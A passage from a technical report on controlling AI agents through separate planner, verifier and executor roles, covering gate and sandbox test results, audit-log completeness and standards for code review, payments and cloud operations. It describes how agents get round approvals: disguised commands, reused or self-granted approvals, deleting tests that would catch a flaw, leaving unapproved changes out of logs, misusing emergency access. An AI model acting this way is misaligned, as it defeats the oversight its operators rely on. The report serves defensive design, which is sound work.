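| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

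Checking the bytes made no difference to the disguised attacks, because those actions were already harmful when the gate judged them and didn't change afterwards. In the 31 cases of altered actions and misused approvals, the number blocked rose from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%) with the check. The two versions differed only in this check, so the improvement is due to it.

The 7.7% covers only disguised attacks. On a separate measure, the version with the sandbox still wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous operations, again counting "ask" as permission. It failed closed in only 87.5% of the fault cases.

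All six refusals of ordinary work came from a mismatch between two settings. The gate allowed the agent to write to its workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's folder. A company could have the same problem if the payroll officer approved a repair that the executor's permissions did not cover.

### Models told to ask first

The researcher also tested whether an instruction could replace the gate. Three models received a rule to get explicit approval before any dangerous action, then judged 150 of the cases five times each. The table uses each model's majority decision and counts a request for approval as permission, as before:

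| Decision-maker | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| Four-role system with sandbox | 9 of 117 | 6 of 54 |

The scoring may make the models look worse than they were. A model that asked for approval before every dangerous action would have followed its instructions perfectly but still scored 100% in the first column. The result shows that telling an agent to ask for approval achieves little if the agent can answer its own question. It doesn't show that the models ignored the rule, although GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated the words "please execute this" as approval.

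The models were also inconsistent. Even at their least random setting, they made the same decision all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Ordinary code would have made the same decision each time. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that models requested over half of the actions with invalid approvals, while a gate carried out none of them.

The models and the system were tested on different numbers of cases, so the comparison is approximate. The models also had no sandbox, and the sandbox accounts for much of the system's advantage.

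### How much the sandbox contributed

An operating-system sandbox can block a change to a protected file even if it doesn't recognise the disguised command attempting it. It can also limit side effects that a digest doesn't cover.

Adding the sandbox reduced the number of disguised attacks permitted from 36 to 9 of 117. These figures came from a model of the sandbox's behavior, so the researcher also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. This is close to the 7.7% predicted for all 117 attacks, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. For those 66 attacks, the model predicted 3.0%, and none of the five attacks it predicted would work was among the five that did.

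Three of the five cases involved deleting files inside the workspace, where the agent was allowed to make changes. Leftover files made a fourth hard to interpret. The fifth was a real escape that deleted a file outside the workspace. The researcher had assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing to a protected area would also block deletion there, but this was not always true.

Switching off the real sandbox showed its value more clearly. In 88 pairs of runs, 45 attacks succeeded only with the sandbox off, and none succeeded only with it on. In an early attempt at this comparison, two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which the researcher then restored.

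Many of the results still rest on the gate's decisions rather than on actions that ran. One person designed the system and the test cases, and ran everything on a single Windows computer. The cases stayed the same while the system went through several versions, so the later versions may handle these cases better than they would handle new ones. The researcher did not test agents working together against the system, which is how chained self-approval happens. The researcher also did not measure how often a person would agree to a persuasive request for wider access.

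### Defects that only running the system revealed

The tests uncovered four programming defects that the researcher had missed when reviewing the design:

- **A refusal that hid an error.** An undefined variable made part of the gate fail every time. The gate turned each failure into a refusal, so the system appeared stricter when part of it did not work.
- **Lost log entries.** When several programs wrote to the log at once, some entries disappeared.
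- **Approval without the contents.** An approval identified the request but not the contents of the file to run. In a test with seven altered actions, two deleted a decoy file. After the researcher tied the approval to the bytes, none of the seven ran.
- **Approval without an end.** The executor accepted an approval that it had already used. The recorded decision looked normal, and the defect appeared only when the researcher used the same approval twice.

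The undefined variable shows a drawback of failing closed. A refusal can mean that a check worked or that it crashed, and counting refusals doesn't distinguish the two. The payroll company would need to test both that the executor accepts good approvals and that it rejects bad ones. The company should also let a test run far enough to change a decoy record, because a correct decision in the log doesn't prove that the executor followed it.

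The share of log entries lost grew with the number of programs writing at once:

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| Two | 9.66% |
| Four | 21.93% |
| Eight | 31.32% |

Some other entries were incomplete, and the software skipped them without a warning. The losses stopped when each program had to wait its turn and confirm that its entry had reached the disk, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Besides serving auditors, the log was also where the executor looked up which approvals it had already used. If the entry for approval 4471 disappeared, the approval could look unused.

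### Events missing from the log

A common way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digest of the one before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an access-control system for agents, the digest of entry i is

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, contents of entry i).

If someone alters an old entry, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Two programs writing at the same time can also break the chain by accident if both attach an entry to the same predecessor. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, queues entries to prevent this.

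A hash chain doesn't protect against an administrator who can rewrite the entire log, since the administrator can recompute every digest. The company can detect this if it regularly stores the latest digest somewhere the administrator can't change, such as with an outside auditor. A payroll log also contains personal data that the company may have to erase. aiAuthZ can erase the encrypted details of an old entry and keep the chain intact, because the chain covers only a digest of those details.

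None of these methods can reveal an event that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log for agents, excludes completeness from its goals. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues removed real events from an agent program's log or added false ones. A hash chain that the program kept over its own log detected none of the 28 changes, while a log kept outside the program detected all of them.

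Zhao proves that the agent's own records aren't enough to show whether it made only approved changes. An agent that made only approved changes during a month could have the same log as one that also made an unapproved change and left it out. An auditor therefore can't distinguish the two cases using any rule based only on the log. Signatures don't help, because the entries that are present are genuine.

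The payroll company therefore needs a record that the executor doesn't write, such as the database's own list of changes. An auditor can match each change in that list to an entry in the executor's log and to an approval from the payroll department, then check for log entries that have no matching change. In a similar example from Zhao, an agent's signed log passes every check and shows three messages, but the mail server delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have failed to log the extra message, or a person may have sent it from the same account. If the agent and the person had separate credentials, the auditor could tell which of them sent it.

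If the list of approvals is complete, a single unapproved change disproves the claim that the officer approved every repair. Confirming the claim is harder, because the auditor has to account for every change. If the company has lost the list of approvals for the hour when a change was made, the auditor can't tell whether the officer approved that change. Zhao recommends reporting that case as undecidable and treating the lost list as a separate failure.

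## Separation of duties in code review, payments and cloud operations

A company that wants separate planner, verifier and executor roles can use several published standards. Few are binding, and the main binding one was written before today's AI agents existed.

### What the standards require, and of whom

NIST's control AC-5 requires an organisation to list the duties that need separating and to set access permissions that keep them apart. The organisation chooses the duties. For example, the discussion reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* says that staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit logs. In the payroll repair, whoever can change the verifier's permissions should therefore not control the record of the verifier's approvals.

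According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, violations can span several systems, so an organisation should consider all its systems together. An agent with no approval rights in the payroll database might still be able to edit the verifier's policy in a code repository.

AC-5 refers to different "individuals or roles", so an organisation could satisfy its wording by giving two agents different roles, even if one of them wrote the other's instructions. A related control, AC-3(2), is closer to the payroll gate. It requires dual authorisation for whichever privileged commands or other actions the organisation chooses, according to the version reproduced by Open Security Architecture, a library of security designs.

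The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires US federal agencies to use controls from NIST's catalogue. AC-5, the control for separation of duties, is in the standard sets for systems where a failure would have a moderate or high impact. A private company must use it only if a contract or another law requires it. Some public bodies outside the federal government also require it. Tarleton State University's *AC-5*, a policy at a public university in Texas, makes separation of duties compulsory for high-impact systems and requires system owners to keep a list of everyone with an administrative account and review it regularly. An agent with such an account would need to be on that list.

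NIST plans to adapt its catalogue to AI through overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a complete set of controls and guidance tailored from a standard set. Two planned overlays cover single agents and multi-agent systems. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposals, and the only outline available covered predictive AI.

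The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, is a voluntary alternative. It contains 191 requirements that an assessor can test, at three levels. One requires agents' credentials to change on a defined schedule. Most live systems should meet at least level 2, which covers personal data and so would include payroll. Level 3 is for regulated industries, critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks.

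According to Beard's summary for the assurance firm LRQA, *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the chapter on agents also requires human approval for high-impact actions and a way to shut an agent down. A customer can bind a supplier to these requirements by contract. OWASP (2026) has announced a separate Agent Control Standard.

Advice on how many agents to use comes from Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents*, which binds nobody.

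| Document | Status | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5 | In force | US federal agencies, for moderate- and high-impact systems, and others bound by law or contract |
| NIST's overlays for agents | Proposed | Nobody yet |
| OWASP's AISVS 1.0 | Published | Suppliers whose contracts require it |
| Microsoft's guidance | Published | Nobody |

### Keeping the decision outside the model

AISVS also covers runtime authorisation, which means checking an agent's permission when it tries to act. Several software engineers have argued that a language model should never decide whether an action is permitted. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) argues that language models produce plausible text but do not understand obligation or revocation. The essay assigns the decision to an authorisation system, and the model works within the limits that system sets.

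Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* describes a system built on the rule that an agent never approves its own action. Oracle's engineers used Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, to check the agent's actions before they run. A policy engine is ordinary code that allows or denies actions according to written rules. In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026), enforcing policies outside the model raised compliance on customer service tasks from 48% to 93%.

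A policy engine can still let an agent approve its own request if the engine relies on facts the agent controls, such as the status of a ticket the agent can edit.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a policy engine in public preview, makes this dependence explicit. At each checkpoint, the host program that runs the agent sends the engine a policy and a complete snapshot of the situation. The engine returns a verdict, and the host enforces it. The engine is stateless, meaning it stores nothing between decisions, so it can't determine who proposed a change or whether someone has already used the approval unless the host includes that history in the snapshot. An agent that can edit the host's records could therefore give the engine a false history, and one that can alter the host could prevent it from enforcing the verdict.

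### Code review

On GitHub, a developer proposes a change to a program by opening a pull request, which shows how the new code differs from the old. Colleagues review it, and someone merges it into the main version. Automated jobs called workflows test the code and may release it. Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, can also open pull requests.

GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that, by default, workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a person approves the run. This matters because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. A hijacked agent could add a line to a test that sends those secrets to an attacker as soon as the test runs, before anyone has decided whether to merge the code.

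Waiting for a person also delays the test results, so in March 2026 GitHub added a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip this approval. Skipping it is reasonable if the workflows have no access to secrets and can't change anything outside the test, but much riskier if they can also release software. The agent must not have administrator rights, or it could change the setting itself.

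Approval to run the tests is separate from approval to merge. *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026) applies AC-5 to merging with the rule that the agent that writes the code must not approve the pull request. That rule leaves out the engineer who gave the agent its task. If the engineer asks Copilot to change how the payroll program calculates overtime and then approves the result, one person has both requested and approved the change. The pull request names Copilot as its author, so a check that only compares the author with the approver would pass it. Separation of duties requires approval from someone other than the engineer who set the task.

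A pull request can change the rules used to check it. GitHub's workflow files are stored in the repository they govern, so an agent that can edit the repository may be able to propose changes to the tests run on its own code. For example, Copilot could introduce a security flaw and delete the test that would have caught it. If GitHub runs the edited workflow, the remaining tests will all pass.

Running the required tests from the version already on the main branch prevents this, but only for that pull request. An agent could propose a harmless-looking tidy-up that weakens a test, wait for someone to merge it, and then add the flaw. A company should therefore have a designated person approve any change to the workflow files or to files that list who may approve what, even when the program's own code stays the same. An approval should also lapse when the agent adds another change, for the same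 reason that the payroll officer signs a digest of the exact repair.

AWS describes two layers of control for coding agents, using its own agent, Kiro, as the example. The first shapes what the agent writes in the developer's editor. The second checks the code when the company builds it and blocks unsafe changes from reaching the live system. This second layer works only if every change goes through the build. In the outage that the Financial Times reported, Kiro changed a live system directly with an engineer's permissions.

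GitHub has a lighter form of approval for issues, the records developers use to track bugs and tasks. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of controls over how agents label, close and assign issues. Each change can carry a reason and a confidence level. According to GitHub's documentation, a change waits for approval if its confidence is below the level the repository has chosen, or if the agent was told only to suggest it.

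This saves people from approving every label, but confidence is a poor measure of how much harm a change could do. If the agent rates its own confidence, it also influences whether anyone reviews the change, and a hijacked agent may be completely confident. It is safer to decide which changes need review by their type. A wrong label is easy to fix, but closing a report of a security flaw could leave the flaw in place for months. Some workflows can also assign an issue to another agent, which may then start working on it.

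### Payments

Microsoft gives payments as a case for using more than one agent, since financial firms often require one agent to prepare transactions and another to validate them. For a supplier's invoice, the work could go like this:

1. The preparing agent reads the invoice and drafts a payment with the supplier's name, account number, amount and invoice number. It has no credential for the bank.
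2. Ordinary code checks that nobody has already paid the invoice and that the account number matches the company's list of suppliers.
3. The releasing party looks up the order and the delivery record and compares them with the draft.
4. If they match, the releasing party approves that exact payment, and the gate sends it to the bank once.

Like any verifier, whoever releases a payment must look up the order and delivery records independently, because a forged invoice could come with forged versions of both.

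The list of suppliers needs as much protection as the payments. Fraudsters often email a company posing as a supplier and ask it to use a new bank account. If the agent that prepares payments can also update the list, it may enter the fraudster's account, and the payment will then pass the check in step 2. Changing an account number should therefore require separate approval from someone who confirms the change by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

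Either an agent or a person can release payments. An agent may be enough for a small invoice from a regular supplier, where the main risk is a typing error, but for a large payment to a new supplier, the company needs a person who can ask why the order was placed.

### Cloud operations

In cloud operations, an agent that manages a company's rented servers and databases needs to change them only occasionally, but with permanent administrator access it could damage any of them at any time. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* recommends giving the agent a credential that is created for one task and expires when the task ends. The credential is also tied to the program running the agent, so a thief can't use a stolen copy without a separate key. Cloudflare enforces the limits on tool calls and network requests rather than through the agent's instructions, and reserves human approval for decisions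 that warrant it.

For example, an agent might watch the server that runs the payroll jobs, with permission only to read its status. When the disk is nearly full, the agent asks to enlarge it. An access system that the agent can't configure checks that the new size is within the budget. It then issues a credential that works for fifteen minutes and only on that disk. If the new size were over budget, a person would have to approve it.

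Changes made with a temporary credential can remain after it expires. Fifteen minutes of broad administrator access is long enough to create a new account with a password that never expires. A temporary credential should therefore not allow its holder to create accounts, change permissions or switch off logs, unless one of those is the approved task.

Emergencies need a different arrangement, because the usual approver may be asleep or the approval system may itself have failed. Many companies keep a powerful account for such cases, known as break-glass access after the glass over a fire alarm. A sound procedure has these steps:

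1. The engineer on duty states the reason and opens the account, which immediately alerts other staff.
2. The access expires after a short period, such as an hour.
3. A separate system records every command where the engineer can't alter the record.
4. Someone else compares the commands with the stated reason the next day.
5. The company replaces the account's credential.

Emergency access relies on detecting misuse rather than preventing it, so the third and fourth steps are essential. They also follow AC-5's principle of keeping the audit log away from the people who control access.

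An agent should not hold the credential for the emergency account, because it could treat a blocked task as an emergency and use the account to bypass the approval it had failed to get. It can still report a problem and suggest a repair to the engineer on duty. If engineers use the emergency account every week, the normal approval process is probably too slow.

Aurelius and Vitruvius recommend a switch that halts an agent, cancels its access and preserves its records for investigators. Unlike giving the agent more power, using the switch should not require a second person's approval, because an unnecessary halt usually does less harm than a delayed one.

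### Choosing which actions need the split

Requiring separate parties for every action would be slow, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Aurelius and Vitruvius suggest sorting decisions into those an agent may make alone, those it must report and those that need approval. They say the business owners who would bear the loss should make this choice, not the developers, and warn that agents end up with full autonomy if the owners don't decide.

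A company can sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether it can undo them:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Label a bug report | Yes, easily | Agent acts alone, and the system logs the change |
| Enlarge a disk within budget | Largely, at some cost | Fixed rule and a temporary credential |
| Merge a change to the payroll program | Usually, until the next payroll run | Approval by someone who did not request the change |
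| Pay a new supplier | Often not | Separate preparer and releaser |
| Change the verifier's policy | Yes, but not what it has already let through | Two people, and no agent |

The last row needs strict control even if no money is involved, because a weaker policy affects every later decision.

For payments, a rough calculation can suggest where to set the threshold. Let q be the share of payments that are wrong, c the share of wrong payments that a reviewer catches, s the share of a wrong payment that the company can't recover, and R the cost of one review. Reviewing a payment of amount A saves more than it costs, on average, when

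A > R / (q × c × s).

Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each review costs £4. If the company never recovers a wrong payment, reviews pay for themselves on payments above £5,000. If it usually recovers half the money, the threshold rises to £10,000. A tired reviewer who catches only 10% would raise the £5,000 threshold to £40,000, which is a reason to send her fewer payments so that she can read each one properly.

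These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that errors are equally common at every amount. An attacker who knows the threshold is £5,000 can ask for ten payments of £4,900, so the company should also limit the total that any supplier can receive in a week without review. The same problem arises when an agent makes many changes to a database, each too small to trigger review.

Making an action reversible often takes less work than reviewing it. Instead of deleting old backups, an agent could mark them for deletion, and a separate program could remove them after 30 days. This works only if the agent can't shorten the delay and someone is likely to notice a mistake before the backups are removed.

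Few actions need three separate agents. If an approved action comes from a fixed list, like updating a tax code, the gate's own code can carry it out. A separate executor agent is more useful when the work needs judgement along the way, such as moving a database to a new server.

### A single agent with tight permissions

Microsoft advises companies to test a single agent first, unless the work crosses security or compliance boundaries, involves several teams or is likely to grow. Multi-agent systems cost more because each agent processes some of the same material, and every handoff adds delay. Each agent also adds credentials to manage and another place where data could leak. Elsewhere, Microsoft recommends choosing the simplest design that fits the work.

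Safety is another argument for using one agent. In MASDRIFT, single agents took actions reserved for the user far less often than deep hierarchies of agents did. Removing a dangerous permission is also simpler than building a reliable process to approve its use.

This argument is weaker for an agent with many jobs. Microsoft acknowledges that a single agent needs permission for every action it might take, which makes its permissions hard to limit. An agent that reads customers' emails, pays suppliers and maintains servers would have all three sets of permissions even while reading a stranger's message.

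Microsoft says that having planner, reviewer and executor roles does not by itself justify several agents, because one agent can often play them all by switching personas and following different instructions. Switching personas may improve a report or a piece of code, but this advice could mislead a company that needs independent approval, because an agent that plans and reviews with one credential is approving its own request. A prototype could perform all three roles well on ordinary tasks without revealing this problem, since nothing in those tasks would tempt or trick the agent into approving something harmful.

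A system with only one agent can still separate duties if the approver is outside the agent. Microsoft's guidance includes approval gates and human review for single agents. The payroll company could have one agent draft the repair, a payroll officer approve it and a short program make the change, so only one of the three roles would use a language model.

A small team can use the same arrangement. In a two-person company, whoever asks the agent to prepare a payment should have the other person release it. If that person is away, the gate can hold the payment for a day and notify them by phone so they have time to stop it. The company can also set low daily limits at its bank, where the agent can't change them, whatever its instructions.

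A business owner who works alone can approve an agent's proposals and catch some of its mistakes, but nobody checks the owner's mistakes. An outside accountant who receives statements directly from the bank can review the payments each month. This review won't stop a bad payment, but it is a check that neither the owner nor the agent controls.
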